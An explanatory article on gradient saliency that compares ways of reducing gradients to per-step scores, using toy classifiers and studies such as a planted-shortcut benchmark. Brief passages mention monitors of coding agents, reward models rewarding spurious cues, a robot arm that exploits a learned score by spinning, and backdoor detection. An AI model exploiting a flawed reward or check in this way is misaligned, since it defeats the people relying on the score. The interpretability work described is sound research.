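# Gradient saliency for scoring the steps of a sequence, and how far the scores can be trusted

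## What it means to credit a step in a sequence classifier

A sequence classifier takes an ordered series of items and returns one classification for the whole series. Gradient saliency scores each item by how strongly the classifier's output responds to changes in it. The method takes little compute and works on almost any neural network, and people use it to find out which part of the input mattered.

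The standard example is a film review, where the items are words and the model classifies whether the reviewer liked the film. Another example is a series of heart monitor readings, which a classifier labels as a normal or an irregular rhythm. *Sequential Interpretability* (Shickel and Rashidi, 2020) reviews methods for both kinds of data together, since the order of the items carries meaning in both.

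A newer case is the transcript of an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a command line. The transcript lists each action the agent took and its result, and the classifier judges whether the agent succeeded at its task. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) ran three language models through customer-service, function-calling and medical tasks, 50 times per task, and built classifiers to tell successful runs from failed ones. The best reached an AUROC of 0.95, meaning it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure of the same task about 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

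A step is one element of the input sequence that receives a score, such as a word, a time point or an action. The analyst partly chooses where one step ends and the next begins. In the function-calling tasks, Gill and colleagues counted every tool call as a step for two models and grouped all the calls in a turn into one step for the third. When they tried both definitions on a subset of tasks, accuracy differed by at most 0.01.

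### Logits, probabilities and slopes

A heart-rate reading is already a number, but the model has to replace a word with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. Longer steps can be embedded too. Gill and colleagues represent each action, and each result that came back, as a list of 3,072 numbers.

The network outputs a logit, the classifier's raw score for a class, which can be any real number. In two-way classification, the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the logit z to a probability. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 4 gives 0.982, and a logit of −4 gives 0.018.

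A classifier with more than two classes produces a logit for each. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to monitor a coding agent and stop runs that are likely to fail. At set points in the run, each model takes in the step count and the three latest actions with their results, and produces logits for "continue", "deliver" and "abort". The probability of failure is e^z for "abort" divided by the sum of e^z over all three answers, where z is an answer's logit. With invented logits of 1, 0 and 2, that is 7.39 / (2.72 + 1 + 7.39), or about 0.67.

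The gradient needs only the idea of a slope. On a curve, the slope at a point is how far the output moves when the input moves a tiny amount, divided by that amount. A classifier has many inputs, so one takes the slope for each input separately and holds the others still:

∂f/∂xᵢ = the limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [f(x with ε added to xᵢ) − f(x)] / ε

The gradient is the list of all these slopes. Covert and Lee (2022), in the lecture slides *Propagation-based explanations*, point out that neural networks are already trained with the same computation. Training works backward through the network to find slopes with respect to its internal weights, and saliency continues back to the inputs. A single backward pass gives the slopes for every step, however long the sequence, so the method takes little computation. The vanilla gradient is the unmodified derivative of one classifier output, a logit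 or a probability, taken once at the actual input.

### Four things "mattered" can mean

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) concedes that the importance of an input has no rigorous definition. A sequence of 200 steps has 200 unknown scores and only one output to determine them, so infinitely many sets of scores are possible until someone decides what the scores should measure. There are at least four things they could measure, and people easily shift from one to another.

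Sensitivity is how much the output would change for a very small change in a step, and the vanilla gradient measures it. This is easy to interpret for a heart-rate reading but harder for a word such as "brilliant", which can't change by a very small amount. Covert and Lee call small changes meaningless for discrete inputs. The gradient with respect to a word's embedding still exists, but it describes movement toward points that mostly correspond to no word.

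A step's contribution is its share of the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on a baseline, a reference input that stands for the step being absent. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) builds the scoring method DeepLIFT on this idea and requires the contributions to add up to the whole difference. The user chooses a baseline to suit the problem. The paper uses the blank background for images of handwritten digits and the expected frequencies of the four letters for DNA sequences.

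Sensitivity and contribution can rank the same inputs in opposite orders, even in a simple linear model. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) imagine a formula, C = 1.05·A + 10·B, that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, A and B. If the person puts $100,000 into A and $1,000 into B, the formula predicts $115,000. An extra dollar returns $10 in B and only $1.05 in A, so B has the higher sensitivity, which is the relevant measure for deciding where to put the next dollar. But A contributes $105,000 of the total and B only $10,000, so A accounts for most of the money. (The paper misprints B's contribution as $1,000.)

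*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no single set of scores can satisfy both notions of credit in general. Even a linear model with D inputs has D + 1 parameters, a weight for each input plus a constant, and D scores cannot represent them all.

The removal effect of a step is how much the output changes when the step is deleted or replaced. With zero as the replacement, it is f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to 0). In the investment formula this equals the contribution, because the formula only adds its terms together. The two differ when steps overlap. Suppose a review contains both "brilliant" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for a positive verdict. Deleting just one of them doesn't change the output, but the contributions must still add up to the full difference in output between this review and a blank one.

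How much this matters depends on the classifier. Ancona and colleagues proved that the contribution methods they studied match the effect of removing inputs, for every possible group of inputs, only when the model behaves linearly. A very shallow network they trained on IMDB film reviews, simpler than most classifiers in use today, was close to linear. Each word's contribution did not depend on context, and all the methods gave equivalent scores.

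The remaining meaning is that the step caused the outcome itself, in the world outside the classifier. This meaning rarely applies to reviews and heart monitors. The word "brilliant" did not make the reviewer like the film, and an irregular reading is a sign of the arrhythmia, not its cause. An agent's actions, however, do produce the success or failure that the classifier is trained to recognise.

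Researchers who train agents use the term "credit assignment" for working out how individual steps contributed to the final result. *InT* (2026) applies the term to the steps of a language model's reasoning. *CORRECT* (2025) uses a strict version, in which a step in a failed run counts as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would have made the run succeed.

Measuring this kind of credit requires reruns. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the state of the computer after a given step, and let the agent continue from there many times. The fraction of successes estimates V, the agent's chance of success from that point, and the effect of step t is the drop V(before t) − V(after t). Each failed run needed 331 continuations on average.

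The reruns also show that reading a transcript is a poor way to judge a step's real effect. Shen and colleagues had four frontier language models read 47 of the failed runs and mark the first mistake in each. At 107 of the 162 steps they marked, the chance of success did not drop. A human engineer did little better, with no drop at 5 of the 10 marked steps that the team checked. These marks are readers' opinions, so they are not evidence of what a trained classifier relies on.

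### A step can sway the verdict without having caused the success

A coding agent asked to fix a bug opens the failing test, edits one line of code, reruns the tests, sees them pass, and writes a closing message saying that all tests pass and the task is complete. A classifier has learned from thousands of transcripts that successful runs tend to end with such a message, and it gives this run a 0.95 probability of success. Deleting the message lowers the probability to 0.40, which is a large removal effect. (Both figures are invented.) But the message had no effect on whether the run succeeded, because that depends on whether the code works.

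A step can also matter to the run but have little effect on the classifier. Deleting the one-line edit from the transcript may barely change the classifier's output, because deletion leaves all the later text in place, including the cheerful ending. If the agent had never made the edit, what came after would have changed and the run would have failed.

Classifiers pick up such habits because training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the cause. *RRM* (2024) illustrates this with reward models, which learn to score answers from pairs with one answer marked as the winner. If the longer answer wins in 80% of pairs, a model can be right 80% of the time by scoring the longer answer higher.

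A classifier can be accurate even when its score depends partly on something the true objective does not reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a model to tell which of two runs of a simulated robot arm was better at reaching a target. The model chose correctly in 96.6% of unseen pairs. But when they trained an arm to maximise the model's score, it folded up and spun on the spot. It reached the target in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true objective. A gradient saliency map helped explain the spinning by showing that the learned score rose with a joint's speed, which the true objective does not reward.

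Later work on language models found the opposite case, in which part of the input decides the real outcome but barely affects the score. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied models that estimate whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. Correctness depends on the problem, but deleting the problem generally changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution's steps did. When one of these models picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the problem and 66.1% without it. The models did not ignore the problem altogether, since changing its numbers affected the scores considerably more than deleting it did, but they seem to check whether the text is consistent.

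For agents, the clearest case comes from the medical tasks of Gill and colleagues. An AI doctor questions a simulated patient, may order tests, and ends by naming a diagnosis. The team withheld the last step from their classifiers because it states the answer being graded. They also reran the cases with an AI doctor that could not order tests, and counted a drop in the success rate only if it was clearly larger than ten percentage points. They could not confirm such a drop for 124 of 150 cases with GPT-5-mini, or for 62% and 72% of cases with the two other models. In those cases, a classifier that relied on the test orders would probably be relying on steps that success did not need, although a smaller drop would not have been counted. The team kept only the cases with a confirmed drop for their evaluation.

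### Faithful and convincing

Scores are faithful if they reflect what the model used. They are "plausible", as the research literature puts it, if people find them convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The worst result may be an explanation that persuades the judge but misdescribes the model.

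The bug-fixing transcript shows how much the two can differ. If the classifier relied on the closing message, scores that single out the one-line edit would be unfaithful, even though programmers would find them convincing and the edit did make the run succeed. Faithful scores would single out the closing message, and most people would mistake them for a malfunction.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human approval as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also reject usefulness as a test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. They don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, and propose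 asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

Six years on, there is no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes it as an open problem, which researchers approach through indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. This is partly because a score can be faithful only as an answer to a particular question. A correctly computed vanilla gradient exactly measures the classifier's sensitivity to a step, but it can badly mislead a reader who takes it for the step's contribution.

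### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Real classifiers are too large for anyone to know in advance what the right scores would be. A toy one avoids the problem. It has three steps, each a single number, and its logit is

z = 4(1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)) − 2·x3 − 1

The first term equals 4 whenever x1 and x2 add up to 1 or more, and 0 when both are 0. Either step is therefore enough by itself, like "brilliant" and "superb" in the film review. The third step acts separately. Shrikumar and colleagues used a small network of the same kind, with two inputs, either of which is enough by itself.

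Now let the input be x = (1, 1, −0.5). The first term gives 4, the third step adds 1, and the constant subtracts 1, so the logit is 4 and the probability is 0.982. To find the gradient, we raise each step slightly in turn. Raising x1 from 1 to 1.01 leaves the logit at 4, and so does raising x2. Raising x3 from −0.5 to −0.49 lowers the logit to 3.98, a slope of −2, so the gradient is (0, 0, −2).

Setting x3 to 0 would lower the logit only to 3 and the probability to 0.953. Setting both x1 and x2 to 0 would lower the logit to 0 and the probability to 0.5. So x1 and x2 look decisive, but the gradient gives each of them a score of zero.

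## How a gradient becomes one score per step

Each step of the toy classifier was a single number, so each step had a single slope. In BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, a word's embedding has 768 numbers, so the gradient holds 768 slopes for that word. The reduction turns those slopes into one saliency score. In one experiment, the scores almost always identified the word a classifier relied on under one reduction, but did so less than half the time under another.

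### Where the method came from

The earliest version needed no reduction because each input feature was a single number and got a single slope. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that input. One of their classifiers separates the flower *Iris versicolor* from two related species by the length and width of its petals and sepals. It takes a vote among the four most similar known flowers, which gives no useful gradient, so they differentiated a smooth approximation of it. The gradients showed that *Iris setosa* differs from versicolor in having smaller petals, and *Iris virginica* in having larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this.

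Four years later, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to neural networks that classify photographs. A pixel in a colour image has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the gradient has three slopes per pixel. The team kept the largest in absolute value as the pixel's score. Their network was trained only on image labels, not object positions, but the saliency maps could still locate objects to some extent. Their entry in a 2013 contest had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

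*Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014), by Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, extended the method to text. Their film-review classifier builds an embedding for each sentence and then combines these embeddings, so a whole sentence can serve as a step. They kept at most the top-scoring fifth of the sentences in each review and gave these extracts to a second, simpler classifier. It was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 83.0% on full reviews and 73.2% on randomly chosen sentences. The high-scoring sentences were clearly informative, but the result can't establish that the first classifier relied on them, because the accuracy was measured on the second.

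In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) plotted every slope for their sentiment examples instead of reducing the slopes to one score per word. Each word in their heat maps is a row of 60 cells, one for each number in its embedding. In "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stands out. They also found a misleading case. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of their three networks had large slopes only in the second clause. But it correctly classified the sentence as very negative and rated the second clause alone as positive, so it must have used the first clause.

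### One forward pass and one backward pass

The procedure has changed little since. *Interpreto* (2025) presents an open-source library for explaining language models. According to its documentation, the library's *Saliency* function runs the model on the input, computes the gradient of an output with respect to the embeddings, and reduces each gradient vector to one score.

A classifier with two words and two numbers per embedding is small enough to run by hand. Let the first word's embedding be (a, b) = (2, 1) and the second's be (c, d) = (1, 0). The network combines them into one hidden number h and squares it to get the logit z:

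h = a − b + 0.5c + d

z = h²

The forward pass gives h = 2 − 1 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.5 and z = 2.25. The analyst then picks the output to differentiate. This example has only one, but with several classes the usual choice is the logit of the predicted class. (Differentiating the probability can give different scores.) Denil and colleagues instead reversed the predicted label, treated the reversed label as correct, and differentiated the resulting training error.

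The backward pass starts at the output. A small change in h changes z by 2h = 3 times as much. A small change in a changes h by the same amount, a change in b does the opposite, and c and d have effects of 0.5 and 1. Multiplying along the way gives the gradient for each word:

first word: 3 × (1, −1) = (3, −3)

second word: 3 × (0.5, 1) = (1.5, 3)

The slopes for both words use the same factor of 3, which the network computes only once. This reuse lets a single backward pass score every step. In a deep network, the backward pass computes the slopes at each layer from those already found in the layer above. Estimating the same slopes by nudging one number at a time would take 200 × 768 = 153,600 extra forward passes for a 200-word text in BERT.

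The reason for reading these slopes as importance is the first-order Taylor approximation, which replaces a curved function with a straight one near a chosen point. If each step's embedding moves by a small amount δ, then

new logit ≈ old logit + the sum over all steps of g · δ

where g is the step's gradient and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In a truly linear model the weights say how much each input counts. Simonyan and colleagues treat the network as linear in the neighbourhood of the actual input and read the gradient as its weights.

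The approximation is accurate for small changes. It predicts that raising a from 2 to 2.1 will raise the logit by 3 × 0.1 = 0.30, and the true rise is 0.31. Replacing the first word's whole embedding with zeros is a much bigger change. The approximation predicts a fall of 3, but the logit falls by only 2, from 2.25 to 0.25. In the toy classifier with two redundant steps, the approximation predicted that removing both would change nothing, but the logit fell by 4.

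### Four reductions

For a gradient g = (g₁, …, gₙ) and an embedding e = (e₁, …, eₙ), the four common reductions give the following scores in the two-word example.

| Reduction | Rule | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | add the slopes and divide by n | 0 | 2.25 |
| L1 norm | add the absolute values of the slopes | 6 | 4.5 |
| L2 norm | square the slopes, add, take the square root | 4.24 | 3.35 |
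| Dot product with the embedding | g₁e₁ + … + gₙeₙ | 3 | 1.5 |

The mean ranks the second word higher, while the other three methods rank the first word higher, even though all four start from the same two gradients.

Under the Taylor approximation, each score measures the effect of a different kind of small change in the embedding. The L2 norm is the highest rate at which the logit can change per unit of distance the embedding moves, in any direction. The L1 norm is the highest rate when each number in the embedding can independently move up or down by the same small amount. Both are maximums over possible changes, so neither can be negative.

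The mean slope describes how the logit responds when every number in the embedding goes up by the same amount. For the first word, the slopes of 3 and −3 cancel, so this change has no effect, even though the logit is highly responsive to other changes. A uniform change like this usually doesn't matter, because no word differs from another by having all 768 numbers slightly higher.

The dot product measures the effect of scaling the embedding up or down. Denil and colleagues arrived at it by going one layer further back. Their network had a vocabulary of 29,493 words, so each word can be represented as a list of 29,493 numbers, with a 1 at that word's place and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of embeddings gives the word's embedding. The slope with respect to the 1 is g · e, so the dot product measures how the output would respond to slightly more or less of the word.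 Researchers usually call this score "gradient times input", and many use it to estimate the word's contribution.

Some researchers also use the name "gradient times input" for a variant that takes the L2 norm of the products g₁e₁, g₂e₂ and so on, instead of adding them up. For the first word, the products are 6 and −3, so the dot product is 3 and the variant is 6.71. The 2025 paper *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* uses the name for the variant, and takes the L1 norm of the plain gradient.

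The choice of score matters less when each step has only three numbers, as a pixel does. Simonyan and colleagues scored each pixel by its largest slope, and the L2 norm is between 1 and 1.73 times that value. For a word with 768 numbers, the L2 norm can be up to 27.7 times the largest slope, so switching scores can easily change the order of two words.

A second reduction is often needed because language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a word may have several scores and a sentence usually has dozens. Interpreto averages them by default and can also take their sum, maximum or minimum. Suppose a 20-token sentence has one token that scores 5 and nineteen that score 0.1, while each token in a two-token sentence scores 1.5. The long sentence scores higher by the sum (6.9 against 3) but lower by the mean (0.35 against 1.5).

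Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm have the advantage of being additive, so the scores of the parts sum to the score of the whole. The ordinary L2 norm is not additive, as the example shows: the norms of the two words sum to 7.59, but the norm of all four slopes together is 5.41.

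### What a change of coordinates does to the scores

The numbers in an embedding are coordinates, and the same classifier can be written in many coordinate systems. If we replace every embedding e with e′ = Ae, where A is any invertible matrix, and have the first layer multiply by A⁻¹ first, the new classifier gives the same output for every text. A score that describes the classifier's behaviour should ideally stay the same too.

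By the chain rule, the gradient in the new coordinates is g′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀg. The dot product becomes

g′ᵀe′ = gᵀA⁻¹Ae = gᵀe

so it survives any invertible linear change. The gradient and the embedding change in opposite ways, and the two changes cancel. For the L2 norm,

‖g′‖² = gᵀ(AᵀA)⁻¹g

which equals ‖g‖² for every gradient only if AᵀA is the identity matrix. The matrices with this property are the rotations and reflections, which keep all distances the same. The mean has no such protection.

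Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the first word's gradient from (3, −3) into (4.24, 0). Its L2 norm is still 4.24, but its mean rises from 0 to 2.12. The second word's gradient goes from (1.5, 3) to (−1.06, 3.18), and its mean falls from 2.25 to 1.06. The mean now ranks the first word above the second, although the classifier is the same. The L1 norms also change, from 6 and 4.5 to 4.24 for both words. The dot products are still 3 and 1.5, but the variant that takes the L2 norm of the products drops from 6.71 to 3 for the first word.

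Stretching a coordinate also changes the L2 norm. If the first number in every embedding becomes ten times as large, its slope becomes a tenth as large, and the two norms fall from 4.24 and 3.35 to 3.01 and 3.00, while the dot products stay the same.

The dot product has its own weakness: it depends on where zero is in the embedding space. If we add (0, 1) to every embedding and have the first layer subtract it, the gradients and their norms stay the same, but the dot products go from 3 and 1.5 to 0 and 4.5. This can come up in practice with BERT, which adds a position vector to each word's embedding before the first layer. The gradient is the same with respect to the word's embedding and the sum, but the dot product depends on which of the two the programmer multiplies the gradient by.

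These results are a good reason to distrust the mean. They help less in choosing among the other rules, because a rule that scores every word zero would give the same scores under any change of coordinates. To choose among them, we need a test where we know which words the classifier used.

### The planted-shortcut experiment

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues built such a test in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021, revised 2022). They begin by observing that methods disagree. In one sentence from a film review, the L2 norm gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of all the tokens, and gradient times input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected the model of relying on actors' names couldn't have told from these scores whether it did.

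To find out which method to believe, the team added texts in which they knew which tokens determined the label. They copied some of the labelled texts, inserted special tokens that occur nowhere else into the copies, and set each copy's label according to those tokens alone. This made the datasets 20% larger. A model trained on the mixture has to classify the original texts from their ordinary content, but it can use the inserted tokens as a shortcut for classifying the copies.

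The team used three kinds of shortcut. In the first, a single token, #0 or #1, indicated the label. In the second, that token indicated the label only if another special token was also present. In the third, both #0 and #1 appeared and their order determined the label, with #0 before #1 meaning label 0. For the two-token shortcuts, the team also inserted single special tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not reliably indicate the label.

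The team combined each shortcut with three datasets. SST-2 has film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB has full reviews about ten times as long, and the third has Wikipedia comments, of which 9% are toxic. They trained both BERT, with 109 million parameters, and an LSTM, with 5.4 million, on each of the nine combinations. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes a text one token at a time.

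Two checks confirm that the models used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contain a shortcut, every model trained on the mixture was at least 99.7% accurate. Models trained only on the original data got 50% on the same texts, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points.

The main measure is precision. With one planted token, it is the share of texts in which that token has the top score. With two, it is the share of planted tokens that score in the top two, averaged over texts. The ranges below cover the three datasets.

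| Model and reduction | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, mean | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 |
| BERT, dot product | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| LSTM, L2 norm | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, mean | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| LSTM, dot product | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

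For BERT, the L2 norm found the planted tokens almost every time, and the L1 norm did equally well. The lowest precision, 0.87, was on the long IMDB reviews. The mean of the same slopes never exceeded a precision of 0.46. The L2 norm also compared well with LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the text and needs much more compute. Even with 3,000 copies per text, LIME's best precision on a two-token shortcut in BERT was 0.88.

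For the LSTM, the dot product did much better than it had for BERT, with perfect precision on single tokens. Its one bad failure was the token in context on IMDB, where its precision was 0.35. The L2 norm's precision was close to 0.5 on all six two-token combinations, as it would be if the method found one planted token and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues warn that a method's success on a single-token shortcut is weak evidence of how it will do on a slightly harder one.

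The team also recorded how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the planted tokens, and these figures help explain why the mean failed. With BERT and single tokens on IMDB, the mean put the planted token first in 41% of reviews, but the token's average rank was 132, worse than the roughly 120 that a random ordering gave in the LSTM runs. In the remaining reviews, the token must have ranked about 223rd on average, close to the end of the list. The mean apparently gave the token an extreme score each time, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

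The mean of a gradient's n numbers equals its L2 norm times cos θ / √n, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the direction in which all n numbers increase equally. If a planted token has a very large gradient that points in no special direction, its mean will be large in magnitude but about equally likely to be positive or negative.

The dot product's failure on BERT looks similar. On SST-2 it ranked the single planted token first 29% of the time, with an average rank of 17. In the other sentences the token must have averaged about 23rd, again near the bottom, so its score stood out but had the wrong sign.

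### Why BERT and the LSTM differed

Bastings and colleagues suggest that the norm works so well on BERT because of the model's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The gradient can therefore flow back without passing through every transformation, which might make it less noisy. They did not test this hypothesis, and BERT and the LSTM also differ in size, training and how they read text. Noise in the LSTM's gradients can't be the whole explanation, because the dot product uses those same gradients and found the single tokens every time.

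The LSTM also may not always have relied on both tokens. Every text in the synthetic test set contains a complete shortcut, so a model that used only #0 or #1 and ignored the context token would still be 100% accurate, as would one that used only whichever of #0 and #1 came first. The lone tokens scattered through the training texts should discourage the LSTM from learning to do this, but neither check rules it out. If it did, a precision of 0.5 would partly reflect how the model worked. However, the dot product usually gave both tokens top scores on ordered pairs, with a precision of 0.81 to 0.92, which is evidence against this explanation, at least for that shortcut.

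The paper states several other limits. Each model was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. The tasks are in English and have only two classes. The shortcuts are all particular words, but models may in practice rely on subtler cues, such as sentence structure. The team expected that other architectures or model sizes could give different results.

Bastings and colleagues blame the choice of reduction for the low detection rate in an earlier study. Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) used the mean and found single planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time. The reduction may be only part of the reason, because the mean reached 0.41 in Bastings and colleagues' own test of the same kind.

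### Tests on other models

A different kind of test supports the case against the mean. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested attribution methods on two multilingual relatives of BERT that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that a faithful method should give similar scores to matching words in an English text and its translation, so they measured the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

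For gradient times input, the mean of the products gave a correlation of 0.06, and their L2 norm gave 0.72, the best result of any method. This mean is the dot product divided by n, so it ranks the words in the same order as the dot product. For the plain gradient, the software took absolute values before averaging, so the mean is an L1 norm divided by n. That mean and the L2 norm both gave 0.57, which need not contradict the BERT results.

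The same experiment also tested guided backpropagation, and the mean it reports for that method is probably a true mean of signed slopes. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at a type of unit that these models don't use in their hidden layers, and its L2 result matches the plain gradient's to four decimal places. That mean, taken without absolute values, gave a correlation of 0.003.

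Agreement between translations is weaker evidence than a planted answer, because a rule that scored each word by a fixed property, such as the size of its embedding, might agree across languages without reflecting what the model did with the text. This is a particular concern for the winning variant because it multiplies by the embedding and its scores change when the coordinates rotate.

The best evidence on newer architectures comes from a test of subject-verb agreement. Arras and colleagues had language models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and took the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The right answer depends on the verb's subject, so they checked whether the subject was among the two top-scoring tokens. They used about 29,000 examples from real text, and for the gradient they reported the better of two results, one using the L1 norm and the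 other the squared L2 norm.

| Model | Gradient norm | Dot product | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| BERT large | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

On BERT the norm again beats the dot product by a wide margin. On GPT-2, from 2019, the norm is middling and the dot product is close to random. On the two Llama models, from 2024, the norm is barely better than random, and the dot product is only a little better than the norm.

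GPT-2 and Llama also have residual connections, so residual connections alone can't make gradient norms reliable. The comparison isn't perfect, because nobody planted the answer here and a model might partly rely on words other than the subject. But AttnLRP, which also needs only one forward and one backward pass but changes how the signal flows back through certain layers, found the subject 88% of the time on both Llama models. So the subject clearly mattered, and the ordinary gradient failed to show it. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results differ so much between model families.

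Nobody appears to have repeated the planted-shortcut comparison on classifiers built from models of 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute compares ways of reducing gradients to scores in a team of AI agents. *GBC* (Yang, Alrabah and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to find which agent's message had most influenced the next one, then had a language model rewrite the instructions of the agents identified as responsible for errors. It differentiated the probability of the generated text, reduced each token's gradient with either an L1 norm or a dot product, and took the mean or the maximum over the tokens in a message.

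They tested this with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B on 100 dialogues in which users book services such as hotels and trains. Each dialogue concerns certain domains, so they could check whether the gradients pointed to the agents responsible for those domains. The two L1 versions identified those agents best for both models.

Yang and colleagues say that this explains why the L1 versions also improved performance the most. That was true for Qwen, where the L1 norm raised the share of dialogues in which the agents fully met the user's goal from 80% to 94% and 95%, compared with 83% and 86% for the dot product. For Llama, the dot product did better. It raised the share slightly, from 57% to 59% and 62%, while the L1 norm lowered it to 54% with the maximum and 7% with the mean. On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service in a shop, neither reduction was consistently better. Rewriting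 instructions adds a lot of randomness of its own, so the check on domains is probably better evidence about the reductions, though it is coarse.

### Which reduction people use

Recent papers still differ in how they reduce the gradient to one score. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), which looks for hidden triggers that make a classifier misbehave, uses the L2 norm of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) sums L1 norms over the tokens of each source. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by their saliency scores, uses the dot product. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) treats the vanilla gradient and gradient times input as separate baselines.

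Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every scoring method rests on mathematical assumptions and that studies should report them along with the scores. They organise the field around five such choices, including the baseline. Their framework treats every input feature as a single number, so the five don't include the reduction to one score. For words, the list should clearly include both the reduction and the rule for merging tokens.

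Software defaults make this easy to miss. Interpreto cites Simonyan and colleagues as the reference for its Saliency function, but by default the function multiplies each gradient by the embedding before reducing it. Anyone who uses the default and reports the result as a vanilla gradient is reporting the wrong method.

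## Why sensitivity is not contribution

A step's gradient measures sensitivity. People usually infer from saliency scores that a step with a large gradient mattered and a step with a small gradient did not. Both inferences are safe if "mattered" refers to sensitivity, but either can be wrong about the step's contribution or the effect of removing it.

The toy classifier from earlier, z = 4(1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)) − 2·x3 − 1, has a gradient of (0, 0, −2) at the input (1, 1, −0.5). Yet removing x1 and x2 together lowers the logit from 4 to 0, while removing x3 lowers it by only 1.

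### Small gradients on steps that matter

Part of the explanation is saturation, which is easiest to see when x2 is 0. At the input (2, 0, −0.5) the logit is again 4, and the slope for x1 is zero because the first term reached its maximum when x1 reached 1. Yet setting x1 to 0 now lowers the logit by 4. The gradient describes only the area around the actual input, where the first term is flat, while the deletion moves x1 below 1, where the term falls.

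Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use almost the same function, 1 − max(0, 1 − x), to argue that the gradient fails a basic requirement. They require that if an input and its baseline differ in only one step and give different outputs, that step gets a non-zero score.

The other part is redundancy, since either x1 or x2 is enough by itself at the original input. Deleting one step and rerunning the classifier reveals saturation in a single step but not redundancy, because the remaining step keeps the logit unchanged.

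Saturation also occurs in large networks. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post by the same team on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, examines an image classifier that gave a photograph a 0.999961 probability of showing a fireboat. The team multiplied each pixel value by its slope and added up the results. In a linear network, the total would equal the change in output from a black image to the photograph, but here it was 0.000046. When the team gradually brightened the photograph from black, the probability had levelled off by 20% of full brightness.

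Some of this flattening comes from using a probability, which can't go above 1. If we treat the prediction as a two-way choice between "fireboat" and everything else, the logit is about 10.2 and the total, converted to the same scale, is about 1.2. So the network had also flattened before its output was converted to a probability. The team also complained that the gradient highlighted irrelevant-looking pixels below a bridge, and thought a fault in the model unlikely because the prediction was correct. This complaint is weaker evidence, since a classifier can be right for a bad reason.

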